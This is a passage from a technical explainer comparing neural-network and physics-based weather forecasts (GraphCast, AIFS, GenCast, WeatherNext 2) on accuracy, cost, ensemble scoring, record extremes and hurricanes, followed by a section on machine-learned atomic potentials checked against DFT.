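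HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere, the thin air above most of the weather. Without the highest of the 13 levels, 50 hPa, GraphCast was significantly better on 96.9% of the remaining targets. Leaving out the next level, 100 hPa, as well raised this to 99.7%. Levels at 50 hPa and above counted for only 0.66% of the network's training error. In later work the team improved several quantities at these heights by changing the weights, so the weakness came from how the network was trained and not from any basic limit.

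At lead times of up to about 12 hours, GraphCast also lost its advantage over HRES in the mountains, and where the ground was high enough it was less accurate than HRES for most quantities. The two were about equally accurate for near-surface temperature 12 hours ahead. Lam and colleagues suspect that the network did not capture well how pressure levels relate to the ground, since over a high plateau some pressure levels lie below the surface and their values are artificial.

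GraphCast improves when trained on more recent data. A version trained on data through 2020 forecast 2021 weather better than one trained only through 2017. Both were competitive with HRES, although ECMWF had upgraded HRES several times during those years.

### Why squared error rewards smooth forecasts

Some of GraphCast's advantage comes from how it treats uncertainty. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit town A or town B, with a wind of 20 metres per second in the town it hits and none in the other. A sharp forecast that names one town is right half the time and wrong by 20 in both towns the other half, so over many such storms its mean squared error is 200 and its RMSE is 14.1. A smooth forecast of 10 in both towns is always wrong by 10, so its mean squared error is 100 and its RMSE is 10, although that outcome can never occur.

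In general, if X is the uncertain true value and f is the forecast,

average of (X − f)² = variance of X + (f − average of X)².

A forecast's expected squared error is smallest when the forecast equals the average of all the possible outcomes, so training on squared error pushes a network towards that average. At short lead times the possible outcomes are close together and the average looks like real weather. By day 8 or 10 they differ widely, and the average blurs fronts and storms. HRES computes one possible course of the weather, which stays sharp, but its RMSE rises if a storm turns up somewhere other than where it was forecast.

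The last stage of GraphCast's training strengthens this effect because it optimizes accuracy up to three days ahead. Versions trained on fewer forecast steps were more accurate at short lead times and less accurate at long ones.

To find out how much of the lead came from blurring, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts. They split each forecast map into waves of different lengths and multiplied the waves of each length by a factor chosen to minimise the squared error on 2017 data, separately for each system, quantity and lead time. GraphCast was still ahead on 88.0% of the 1,380 targets afterwards, down from 90.3%. The blurring usually narrowed the gap without reversing it, so smoothing explains part of the size of GraphCast's lead but few of the targets on which it was ahead.

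The test favours GraphCast because a filter of this kind blurs the whole globe equally, whereas a network can blur an uncertain storm and keep the sharp, predictable temperature contrast along a coastline. The mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble would be a stronger baseline on RMSE, because averaging the members smooths the forecast only where they disagree. Lam and colleagues mentioned this option but left it for future work, partly because the ensemble then ran at a lower resolution than HRES.

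### AIFS in daily use

GraphCast's 2018 forecasts started from ERA5, which is released several days late, so they could not have been issued at the time. ECMWF has since built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which starts from the same operational analysis as the physics-based model. Like GraphCast, AIFS uses two past states to predict the next six hours. It was trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's more recent operational analyses. The single-forecast version, AIFS Single, went into regular service on 25 February 2025, and an ensemble version followed in July.

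In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that both versions beat the physics-based forecasts for most quantities, typically with 5% to 15% lower errors in the medium range. Rainfall forecasts improved by about 10%. AIFS also made fewer large errors in near-surface temperature, especially in calm winter weather, when cold air collects near the ground and physics-based models tend to perform poorly. The gain is similar to GraphCast's gain on its headline measure in 2018, which suggests that the earlier result did not depend on using past data.

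The baseline was also strong. AIFS was compared with ECMWF's physics-based model after a November 2024 upgrade that improved its ensemble's upper-air scores more than any other single upgrade since 2011.

The choice of reference data affects the scores even when both models are checked against the same data. *AIFS* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, scores both AIFS and the physics-based model against ECMWF's operational analysis. By this measure, AIFS did worse on day 1. But when the paper compared both models with weather-balloon measurements, AIFS went from worse to better for temperature at 100 hPa over the northern mid-latitudes. The physics-based model helps produce the analysis, so the analysis can favour that model early in the forecast. The paper also found that AIFS forecasts vary somewhat less than the physics-based ones, a sign of the same smoothing as in GraphCast.

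ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. The new physics-based version, Cycle 50r1, has a new model of the ocean and sea ice, described in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1* (Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, 2025). Its data assimilation now treats the ocean and atmosphere together, using measurements from floats, ships and elephant seals that carry sensors. AIFS version 2 adds snow cover, ocean waves and a higher level of the stratosphere. It forecasts the stratosphere much better than version 1, which is further evidence that GraphCast's weakness there was avoidable.

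Forecasts of ocean waves can be checked with less reliance on the analysis, because buoys and satellites measure waves directly. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that AIFS's medium-range errors in wave height were about 10% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based wave model, against both buoy and satellite measurements.

According to ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), AIFS Single version 2 is also somewhat less smooth than its predecessor and has a more realistic Hadley circulation, the large overturning flow of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Version 1's vertical winds were too strong near the top of the atmosphere. These corrections did not directly improve the verification scores. A model can thus become more physically realistic without scoring better, and the reverse is also possible.

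### Cost and energy

GraphCast takes less than a minute on one chip designed for neural networks, and HRES takes about an hour on 11,664 processor cores. The chip and a processor core do very different amounts of work per second, so dividing core-hours by chip-hours gives no useful ratio. HRES also produces a more detailed forecast.

The speedup at matched error has no finite value for most of the 2018 targets, because no physics-based run was as accurate as GraphCast. HRES was the most accurate single physics-based forecast available, and GraphCast beat it. A coarser HRES would have used less compute but been even less accurate. For large-scale weather, GraphCast is therefore more accurate and also uses less compute.

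Energy is a better basis for comparing computing requirements because it does not depend on how many machines share the work. ECMWF (2025) said at launch that the AIFS ensemble produces forecasts more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. However, the AIFS ensemble has a grid spacing of 31 km, so it cannot provide the detail of the physics-based ensemble, which has a spacing of 9 km. Making a physics-based model's cells 3.4 times as wide leaves about a twelfth as many of them and allows time steps about 3.4 times as long, which should cut its energy use roughly 40-fold. By that estimate, a physics-based forecast at 31 km would use about 25 times as much energy as AIFS, but it would also be less accurate than the 9 km version, which AIFS already outperforms.

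These figures exclude training. GraphCast trained for four weeks on 32 chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours, enough to run some 1.3 million of its forecasts. If a GraphCast forecast saves about as much energy as an AIFS forecast, the training used as much energy as roughly 1,300 physics-based forecasts. At four forecasts a day, the savings would equal the energy used in training in less than a year.

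ERA5 took far more resources to produce. In *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (2026), a set of slides, Pinnington gives figures of 15 billion for producing ERA5, 180,000 for one HRES forecast and 0.3 for one AI forecast. The slide mentions gains in time and energy but gives no unit. The last two figures imply a 600,000-fold saving, which is hard to reconcile with ECMWF's 1,000-fold figure, although ECMWF's figure is for ensembles.

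Producing ERA5 took about as much computing as 83,000 HRES forecasts. If each AI forecast saves at least 99.9% of the computing for the forecast it replaces, a service that replaced four single physics-based forecasts a day would need about 57 years to save as much computing as ERA5 used. One that replaced four 51-member ensembles a day, with each member using as much computing as HRES, would need a little over a year.

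Both periods are probably too long, because ECMWF built ERA5 mainly for weather and climate research, and many networks have now trained on it. However, the work is not strictly one-off, since ECMWF is about to start producing a successor, ERA6. ECMWF has not yet saved the resources that physics-based forecasts use, because it runs them alongside AIFS.

### Where the starting state comes from

AIFS replaces only the forecast model. Observations still go through physics-based data assimilation, and AIFS starts from the resulting analysis, converted to its coarser grid. GraphCast's starting states came from ERA5, which relies on the same kind of assimilation. The 5% to 15% gain therefore comes from replacing the forecasting step alone, in a system whose training data and starting state both depend on physics-based assimilation. Lam and colleagues similarly say that their approach should not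 be regarded as a replacement for traditional methods.

This dependence has caused practical problems. After an upgrade to the physics-based system changed the soil moisture in the analysis, AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which Pinnington calls "rain pox". The network had correctly learned that wet soil goes with rain, but it overestimated how much wet soil causes rain. ECMWF corrected the analysis and retrained the network with less weight on soil moisture, which also improved its scores slightly.

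In tests of the May 2026 upgrade, AIFS version 1 made errors up to 20% larger in near-surface temperature when it started from the new analysis, even though the new analysis was meant to be better. ECMWF therefore trained version 2 on several months of experimental data from the new system and released it on the same day as the upgrade. This removed the general loss of accuracy but left a small one in Arctic temperature, probably because the extra data included little winter sea ice. Even there, according to ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, the AIFS ensemble generally beats the physics-based model when forecasts are checked against observations. A physics-based model doesn't need such retraining, although its fitted formulas may need new constants.

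ECMWF is also developing AI-Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP), an approach in which a network forecasts without the analysis. The network trains on historical observations of the atmosphere, ocean and land to predict future observations from past ones. Unlike data assimilation, this doesn't require a detailed physical model of how each satellite instrument works. The network can also estimate wind where nobody measured it, because it has learned how wind measurements relate to satellite data from the same area.

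Pinnington's slides describe AI-DOP's forecasts as the first medium-range forecasts made directly from observations, and report that accuracy improved across the May, June and August 2025 versions. They do not claim that AI-DOP has overtaken the physics-based model, and they list more accurate forecasts only as a potential benefit. Speed may be a more immediate advantage, since a service that skips data assimilation can issue warnings sooner.

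## Forecast probabilities and record-breaking weather

HRES and GraphCast each produce one forecast, so a flood manager cannot tell from either whether a dangerous storm is likely or only possible. Weather services therefore also run ensembles. ECMWF's ENS computes the physics-based forecast 51 times, with slightly different starting states and small random changes to the model's fitted formulas. If 17 of the 51 members predict more than 50 mm of rain for a town, the forecast chance of that much rain is one in three.

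Ensembles also allow a cleaner comparison between networks and physics-based models, because each member of a good ensemble is an outcome that could happen, whichever kind of model produced it. A single forecast from a network trained on squared error, such as GraphCast, tends towards the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths storms away.

### Scoring an ensemble

The usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better forecasts. For an ensemble it is

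CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|,

where y is the value that occurred, and X and X′ are two members picked at random. The average of |X − y| is the typical error of a member, and the average of |X − X′| is the typical difference between members. A single forecast has no such difference, so its CRPS is just its absolute error.

Suppose three members forecast 20, 22 and 27 °C, and the temperature turns out to be 26 °C. The errors are 6, 4 and 1, which average 3.67. The average difference between two members, over all nine ways to pick them if the same one can be picked twice, is 3.11. The CRPS is the average error minus half the average difference, or 3.67 − 1.56 = 2.11 °C. A single forecast of 23 °C, the mean of the three, would have scored 3. A narrower ensemble of 22, 23 and 24 °C has the same mean but scores 2.56, because its members are closer together and their mean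 is just as far from the actual temperature. If the temperature had been 23 °C, the narrow ensemble would have scored 0.22 and the wide one 1.11. Over many forecasts, the score is lowest when the spread of the members matches the real odds.

A small ensemble gets a slightly worse CRPS than a large one of the same quality. Researchers comparing ensembles of different sizes often correct for this by averaging the differences only over pairs of distinct members, which lowers the CRPS in the example to 1.33.

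For a yes-or-no event, the equivalent measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. One of the three ensemble members was above 25 °C, so the ensemble gave a probability of 1/3 that the temperature would exceed 25 °C. It did, so the Brier score is (1/3 − 1)² = 0.44. Adding up the Brier scores for every possible temperature threshold gives the CRPS. Forecasters usually report either score as a skill, the percentage by which it is lower than a baseline's.

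### GenCast, AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 2

Google DeepMind's GenCast was the first network to clearly beat ENS at high resolution. It uses diffusion, as AlphaFold 3 does to place atoms. Given the two most recent states of the atmosphere, the network refines random noise in many passes into a plausible state 12 hours later. It repeats this process until the forecast reaches 15 days, and different noise produces a different ensemble member. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), in *GenCast*, report that the network generates an ensemble in 8 minutes and beat ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets, each a combination of quantity, height and lead time as in the GraphCast test. Nature Asia gives 97.2% for the version published in *Nature* in 2024.

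That test had the same weakness as GraphCast's, since the researchers scored GenCast against ERA5 but ENS against ECMWF's own operational analysis. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), the paper behind Google DeepMind's later WeatherNext 2, points this out and instead compares neural networks in the operational setting, with GenCast as the baseline.

ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, is trained directly on the CRPS (Lang and Magnusson, 2025, *AIFS ENS becomes operational*). During training, the network makes two forecasts from the same starting state, with different random noise in its middle layers, and its 229 million weights are adjusted to lower the CRPS of the pair. The spread term in the CRPS is zero when the two forecasts are identical, so training largely stops favoring blurred forecasts. AIFS ENS also needs only one pass through the network for each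 step, whereas a diffusion model needs many. WeatherNext 2 uses the same kind of training.

ECMWF compared AIFS ENS with ENS on forecasts from March 2024 to March 2025, a period after the network's training data ended. AIFS ENS was better for most quantities, by up to 25%.

| Quantity | Checked against | Better ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Most upper-air quantities | Analyses and weather balloons | AIFS ENS |
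| Temperature at 100 hPa (about 16 km up) | Analyses and, less clearly, balloons | ENS |
| Temperature at 2 m | Ground stations | AIFS ENS at all lead times |
| Rainfall over 24 hours | Ground stations | AIFS ENS in the first half of the forecast |
| Wind speed at 10 m | Ground stations | ENS |

ENS also scored better in the first days when ECMWF compared forecasts with its own analyses, which tend to favour the physics-based model early in a forecast. This advantage disappeared in comparisons with balloon and ground station observations.

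An independent test supports the result for wind near the ground. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared both ensembles at 9,246 stations from September to November 2025 and found that the CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse than that of ENS at every lead time. They suspect that ENS benefits from its finer grid of 9 km, against about 30 km for AIFS ENS. Both ensembles did worse than a forecast made from the last 50 measurements at each station. However, Haiden and Chevallier quote ECMWF's technical advisers as saying that AIFS was better for 10 m wind, especially over Europe and in flatter terrain.

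Two events from April 2025 show the effect of the coarser grid and its limits. Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours on the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early warning of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, and AIFS ENS fell further short. During a heatwave in France two weeks later, ENS forecasts were too cool even a day ahead, while AIFS ENS had begun to forecast higher temperatures about a week before. Lang and Magnusson also list faults that a physics-based model would be less likely to have, such as traces of rain in deserts and odd pressure values near mountains.

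### The test on record-breaking weather

A network could have a good average score, which depends mostly on ordinary days, and still fail in weather more extreme than any in its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this for GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and a similar network, Fuxi. For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. Anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 counted as a record. The year 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave covers many neighbouring cells at several times, so there were far fewer separate events.

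Over all days of 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three networks forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had lower errors than the networks at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller beyond day 5. The results for 2018 were similar.

The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They forecast hot records too cool and cold records too warm, and they forecast too few records overall. Their forecasts seemed capped near the most extreme values in the training data. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and HRES only mildly underestimated the largest heat and wind records. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to extrapolation. A physics-based model solves the same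 equations at 45 °C as at 35 °C, whereas a network interpolates between weather patterns in its training data.

### The forecaster's dilemma

One problem with this test is that its cases are chosen by their outcome. Suppose the same weather pattern occurs on ten days, and the temperature reaches 34 °C on nine of them and a record 40 °C on the other. A forecaster who always predicts 40 °C has no error on the record day, while one who always predicts the average, 34.6 °C, is off by 5.4 °C. Over all ten days, however, the first has an RMSE of 5.7 °C and the second 1.8 °C. Forecasters who expect to be judged only on extreme events therefore do best by always predicting them, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

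Zhang and colleagues ran two checks to address the dilemma. In the first, they raised or lowered each model's forecasts by varying amounts and counted both missed records and false alarms. HRES missed fewer records for the same proportion of false alarms. In the second, they kept only cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. This left far fewer cases, but HRES was again more accurate.

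Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that HRES and these networks forecast different things. The networks approximate the average of the possible outcomes, which is less extreme than the worst one, while HRES computes a single outcome. In Wessel and colleagues' data on the heat records of 2022, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the ENS mean more than 80% of the time and had a much lower error, although both come from ECMWF's physics-based model. Much of HRES's advantage on records could therefore come from comparing a single run with an average.

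The objection does not explain all the evidence, though. If GraphCast's forecast were a perfect average of the possible outcomes, it would have a lower squared error than HRES on any set of cases chosen before the outcome was known. The cases in which both models forecast a record are such a set, and HRES had the lower error on them. GraphCast's forecasts of records were therefore probably flawed, as well as muted by design. However, Wessel and colleagues cite other work finding that, after statistical correction, single-forecast networks carried more information about extremes than their physics-based counterparts.

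### Ensembles on the heat of 2022

Wessel and colleagues avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They used forecasts of the temperature 2 m above land in 2022, up to five days ahead, from ENS, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast. All three started from ECMWF's operational analyses, which also served as the reference.

They also included ENS after a standard correction called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), because weather services seldom publish raw model output. EMOS replaces the members with a bell curve whose mean and variance are

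μ = a + b m + seasonal terms, σ² = γ + δ s²,

where m and s² are the mean and variance of the ensemble. The seasonal terms contain two more fitted numbers, so each grid cell and lead time has six. Wessel and colleagues fitted them to ENS forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

Small corrections to a forecast can greatly change the probability of a record. Suppose ENS forecasts 30 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C where the record is 33 °C. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a new record is about 0.1%. If past forecasts there were 1 °C too cool and their errors were 50% larger than the spread, EMOS shifts the forecast to 31 °C with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, and the chance of a record rises to 9%.

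The table gives CRPS and Brier scores for forecasts 72 hours ahead, and the share of missed records as a range over all lead times.

| Ensemble | CRPS, all days | Brier score, heat records | Heat records above every member | Records observed for each one forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | Baseline | Baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| ENS with EMOS | 14% lower | 14% lower | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| GenCast, operational | 17% lower | 21% lower | 11–21% | About 0.95 |
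| WeatherNext 2 | 25% lower | 24% lower | 9–17% | 0.97 |

ENS missed many records because its members were too similar and too cool near the ground. When London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, the measured temperature was higher than any ENS member had forecast 36 or 12 hours earlier, but the networks gave such heat a substantial probability.

The share of missed records is the most striking column, but it is less reliable than the Brier score because it counts only days on which a record was broken. An ensemble can lower this share by forecasting too many records, as EMOS did, with about 1.4 forecast for every one that occurred. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members to ENS's 50, which gave it a few more chances of reaching the observed value. The Brier score also penalises false alarms, and on it both networks beat ENS at every lead time and in every region. Their advantage shrank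 from about 30% at 12 hours to between 14% and 18% at five days.

Correcting ENS with EMOS removed a little over half of WeatherNext 2's lead, 14 of 25 percentage points on the CRPS and 14 of 24 on the Brier score for records. WeatherNext 2's scores were still about 13% and 12% lower (better) than the corrected ensemble's. These smaller figures are the better estimate of the performance gap, since EMOS is an ordinary regression method that several weather services already use. The operational version of GenCast was only about 3% better than the corrected ensemble on the CRPS, but about 8% better on records.

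The correction also works on neural network forecasts. When Kocsis and Baran applied a version of EMOS to wind forecasts from both ECMWF ensembles, the physics-based ENS kept a significant lead over the neural AIFS ENS only for the first four days and on day 15. The two were statistically indistinguishable in between.

### How firm the result is

The ranking of forecasts on records depends on which dataset serves as truth. In 2022 ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818 heat records and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, the two operational networks lost most of their advantage, and ENS had the better Brier score for records at 72 hours. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 clearly beat ENS when scored against ERA5 but came last against the operational analysis. The networks evidently reproduce the biases of their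 training data.

Measurements at 5,778 weather stations are a more neutral reference, although both analyses also use such measurements. Against the station measurements, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% lower than ENS's at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. The gain at 72 hours is less than half the 24% measured against the operational analysis. The networks missed 50–52% of the stations' records, while ENS missed 62–63%. The AI ensembles thus forecast heat records in 2022 better than ENS did, but their advantage was smaller than in the headline figures.

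Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, in a single year, and ECMWF has since given ENS a finer grid. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in cold and wind, and judging by the station tests of AIFS ENS, wind is where it would be riskiest to assume that the heat result holds. Wessel and colleagues checked that the forecast intensities above the old records were reliable, but they did not show whether the networks' errors grow with the margin of the record. They say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and show only that such limits did not make the networks' forecasts of record heat worse than those of ENS.

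Zhang and his co-author Engelke suspect that AI ensembles will have similar limits because those networks also train on ERA5, according to Dumé (2026) in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues said their own test of AI ensembles was still under way.

### Tropical cyclones

Wessel and colleagues do not establish whether networks can forecast unprecedented tropical cyclones, which are too rare for that kind of statistical test. Forecasters judge cyclone forecasts by track (the path of the storm's centre) and intensity (the strength of its strongest winds). The track depends mainly on large-scale winds, which networks forecast well. The strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye that a grid of about 30 km can barely resolve. Consistent with this, Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS had substantially smaller position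 errors than the physics-based model but generally larger intensity errors, because it made storms too weak.

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) checks its forecasts and those of many models after every season, comparing each forecast position with the one that its experts settle on afterwards. It measures skill as

skill = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b,

where e_f is the forecast's error and e_b is the error of a simple statistical model that knows the storm's recent motion and the habits of past storms but nothing about the current atmosphere. A forecast that misses by 60 nautical miles where the simple model misses by 200 has a skill of 70%. The official Atlantic forecasts of 2025 reached 72% at 48 and 60 hours. All models in a comparison have to forecast the same storms at the same times.

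*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 2025. In the Atlantic, the average of Google DeepMind's AI ensemble predicted tracks slightly better than the official forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model ranked near the middle of the models up to 72 hours but came close to DeepMind's at four and five days, while the main US global model was among the worst. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model beat the official forecast and every blend of models from two to five days ahead.

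It also did well on intensity, unlike AIFS. In the Atlantic it was the best model, though the official forecasts were better at 12 and 96 hours and about equal at other lead times. In the eastern Pacific it was the best individual model up to 48 hours, after which regional physics-based models designed for hurricanes did better. Neural networks therefore don't inevitably underestimate storm intensity.

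The official forecast may already reflect deep learning, because the forecasters consult all the available models. In a National Weather Service interview, Wallace Hogsett of the National Hurricane Center describes how forecasters tested AI tools before relying on them and began using them as guidance during the 2025 season. The individual physics-based models are a better comparison, and DeepMind's lead over most of them was larger than its lead over the official forecast. Slides from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, report that DeepMind's track forecasts for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, were considerably better than those of any other individual model and about as good as the official ones or slightly better.

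One season is a small sample. The NHC issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic and 298 in the eastern Pacific, many of them successive forecasts of the same storm, and DeepMind's model was not yet available for the first two Atlantic and first five Pacific storms. The model has kept its lead on tracks in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) cites figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC, in which DeepMind's track forecasts were more accurate than the official ones and all other public guidance in both basins up to 10 September. Many storms were still to come, since the Atlantic season usually peaks around that date, and the NHC will not publish its own verification until the season ends.

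## The accuracy of machine-learned potentials against density functional theory

Researchers who simulate atoms rarely have a measurement for every arrangement they study, so they usually check a machine-learned potential against density functional theory (DFT), the physics-based method used to generate its training data. The score then measures how closely the potential reproduces DFT results, which have errors of their own.

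### How DFT finds an energy

The energy of a group of atoms determines which structure is stable, how much heat a reaction gives off and how strongly each atom pushes on its neighbours. This energy is hard to calculate because the electrons all repel one another, and the computation needed to solve the Schrödinger equation for them exactly grows exponentially with their number.

DFT works instead with the electron density ρ, a single number at each point in space that gives how thickly the electrons are spread there. For fixed nuclei, the energy of the electrons is

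E[ρ] = T[ρ] + V[ρ] + J[ρ] + E_xc[ρ].

T is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they did not interact, V is their attraction to the nuclei, and J is the repulsion within a smooth cloud of charge with density ρ. The exchange-correlation energy E_xc covers everything else, mainly the effects of electrons avoiding one another and not repelling themselves. Its exact form is unknown, and chemists call each approximation to it a functional. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that DFT would be exact with the right formula for E_xc, which is the same for every molecule and material.

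The electron density depends on the forces on the electrons, and those forces depend on the density, so a program has to find both together. It starts from a guess, usually the sum of the densities of separate atoms. It then computes the potential acting on each electron, solves the equation for a single electron in that potential, places the electrons in the lowest-energy solutions, and adds up the densities of those solutions to get a new density. It repeats this cycle, known as the self-consistent loop, until the density stops changing.

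Semilocal functionals use only the density at each point and local quantities such as how steeply it changes there. PBE, the standard choice for metals and other solids, is semilocal. Hybrid functionals add a more exact treatment of exchange that links distant points, so they take more computation. Luise and colleagues compare both kinds on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of molecular energies with reference values from quantum methods that take much more computation. The errors below are in kcal/mol.

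| Functional | Type | Weighted average error on GMTKN55 | Average error on 76 reaction barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | Semilocal | 8.35 | 7.84 |
| B97M-V | Semilocal | 5.56 | 4.15 |
| B3LYP | Hybrid | 6.38 | 5.10 |
| ωB97M-V | Hybrid | 3.23 | 1.33 |

Chemists generally want errors below about 1 kcal/mol for reactions, a standard they call chemical accuracy, and none of these functionals reaches it. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (Abdallah, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of functional can change the calculated rate of ammonia synthesis by up to a factor of 100.

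### From atomic positions to forces

A machine-learned potential predicts the energy that DFT would give, but does not model the electrons explicitly. Its inputs are the position and element of each atom, and sometimes the total charge and spin (a measure of how many electrons are unpaired). *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, Meta's Universal Models for Atoms.

The program first links each atom to every other atom less than 6 Å away. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that depends only on its element. The atoms then pass messages along these links and update their lists much as GraphCast's mesh points do, and each message depends partly on the distance and direction between the two atoms. Several rounds of messages let an atom influence others beyond 6 Å, provided that there are atoms in between to pass the information on. Finally, a small network turns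 each atom's list into an energy eᵢ, and the total is

E = Σ eᵢ.

The force on an atom is the downhill slope of the total energy as the atom moves:

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the atom's position. If moving an atom 0.01 Å to the right lowers the energy by 5 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), the force is 500 meV/Å to the right. Because the whole network is one differentiable formula, a computer can obtain the slopes for all the atoms in a single backward pass. The slope of the energy as the whole sample stretches gives the stress.

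Training compares these predictions with DFT results. A common loss function is

L = λ_E × average of |E − E_DFT| / n + λ_F × average of |F − F_DFT|,

where n is the number of atoms and the constants λ_E and λ_F set the relative weight of energies and forces. The forces carry most of the information. A DFT calculation on 100 atoms yields one energy but 300 force components, three for each atom.

Researchers often report the energy error per atom. In a cell of 100 atoms, an error of 1 meV per atom makes the total energy wrong by 100 meV, or 2.3 kcal/mol, which is more than twice the limit for chemical accuracy. A reaction energy is the difference between two totals, so the errors cancel if the totals for the reactants and the products are both 100 meV too high. If one is 100 meV too high and the other 100 meV too low, the reaction energy is wrong by 200 meV. An error of 100 meV in a reaction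 barrier, the energy that atoms need to get from one arrangement to another, changes the predicted rate at room temperature about 50-fold.

Wood and colleagues therefore suggest an accuracy target of 10 to 20 meV per atom for crystals, where scientists mostly compare energies per atom, and 43 meV (1 kcal/mol) for an entire molecule.

### What a score against DFT can show

A potential can at best equal DFT when DFT is the reference. Against experiment, its error lies within a range set by two numbers:

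|DFT's error| − |copying error| ≤ |potential's error| ≤ |DFT's error| + |copying error|.

Suppose a functional puts a reaction barrier 8 kcal/mol too low, and a potential reproduces the functional's value to within 1 kcal/mol. The potential's barrier is then 7 to 9 kcal/mol too low. It could be slightly more accurate than the functional's, but only by luck, and a network that fit the functional more closely would bring the error nearer to 8 kcal/mol. Luise and colleagues likewise say that force fields trained on DFT data inherit its limitations.

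The correct answer depends on which version of DFT a user wants to match. UMA's training data come from five databases with different DFT settings, so its input includes a label for the settings to match, and changing the label changes the predicted energy for the same atoms.

A machine-learned potential's advantage over DFT is that it needs less computation, so its accuracy scores are mainly useful for deciding whether its results are close enough to DFT's for a particular job.

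### Errors on molecules, surfaces and porous materials

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) introduced OMol25, the largest collection of molecular training data. The dataset contains more than 140 million DFT calculations with ωB97M-V, the most accurate functional in the table above. Its structures have up to 350 atoms and cover 83 elements. They include fragments of proteins bound to drug-like molecules, metal complexes, battery electrolytes and molecules partway through reactions. The researchers generated the reaction structures by applying an artificial force that pushed selected atoms together or apart until a reaction occurred, then sampling structures along the path.

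The test molecules have chemical formulas that do not appear in the training data, so a network could not score well by recognising a slightly distorted copy of a training molecule. The table gives average errors against DFT for two recent UMA models, the small UMA-S-1.2 and the medium UMA-M-1.1. Energy errors are for the whole structure, in kcal/mol, and force errors are in kcal/mol per Å.

| Test | UMA-S-1.2 | UMA-M-1.1 |
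|---|---|---|
| Energy, new chemical formulas | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| Forces, new chemical formulas | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Energy differences between shapes of one molecule | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Interaction between a protein pocket and a ligand | 1.54 | 1.77 |
| Energy, held-out reactions | 2.20 | 1.77 |
| Forces, held-out reactions | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Adding or removing an electron | 4.08 | 3.15 |
| Changing the spin | 5.69 | 7.73 |

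Structures in OMol25 have 50 atoms on average, so an energy error of about 1 kcal/mol is roughly 1 meV per atom. For comparing the shapes of a flexible drug molecule, both models are practically as good as the DFT they were trained on. Their errors are many times larger when the number or arrangement of electrons changes. This is expected, since the input contains only one charge and one spin for the whole structure, and the network has to infer from the atoms' positions where an extra electron would go. Levine and colleagues report that larger networks cut the errors by nearly half for adding or removing an electron but by only about a quarter for spin, and they doubt that size alone will solve the problem.

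For crystals, Wood and colleagues report that UMA-M-1.1 has errors on a standard test set of 18 meV per atom for energy, 51 meV/Å for force and 4.2 meV/Å³ (about 0.7 gigapascals) for stress. Its force error on molecules with new formulas is about a tenth as large. In catalysis, models are usually tested on the adsorption energy, the change in energy when a molecule attaches to a surface. UMA-M-1.1 predicts it with an average error of 32 meV on familiar kinds of surface and molecule, compared with 149 meV for the best earlier network in the comparison. When both the surface and the molecule are of unfamiliar kinds, the error is 46 meV for UMA-M-1.1 and 307 meV for the earlier network.

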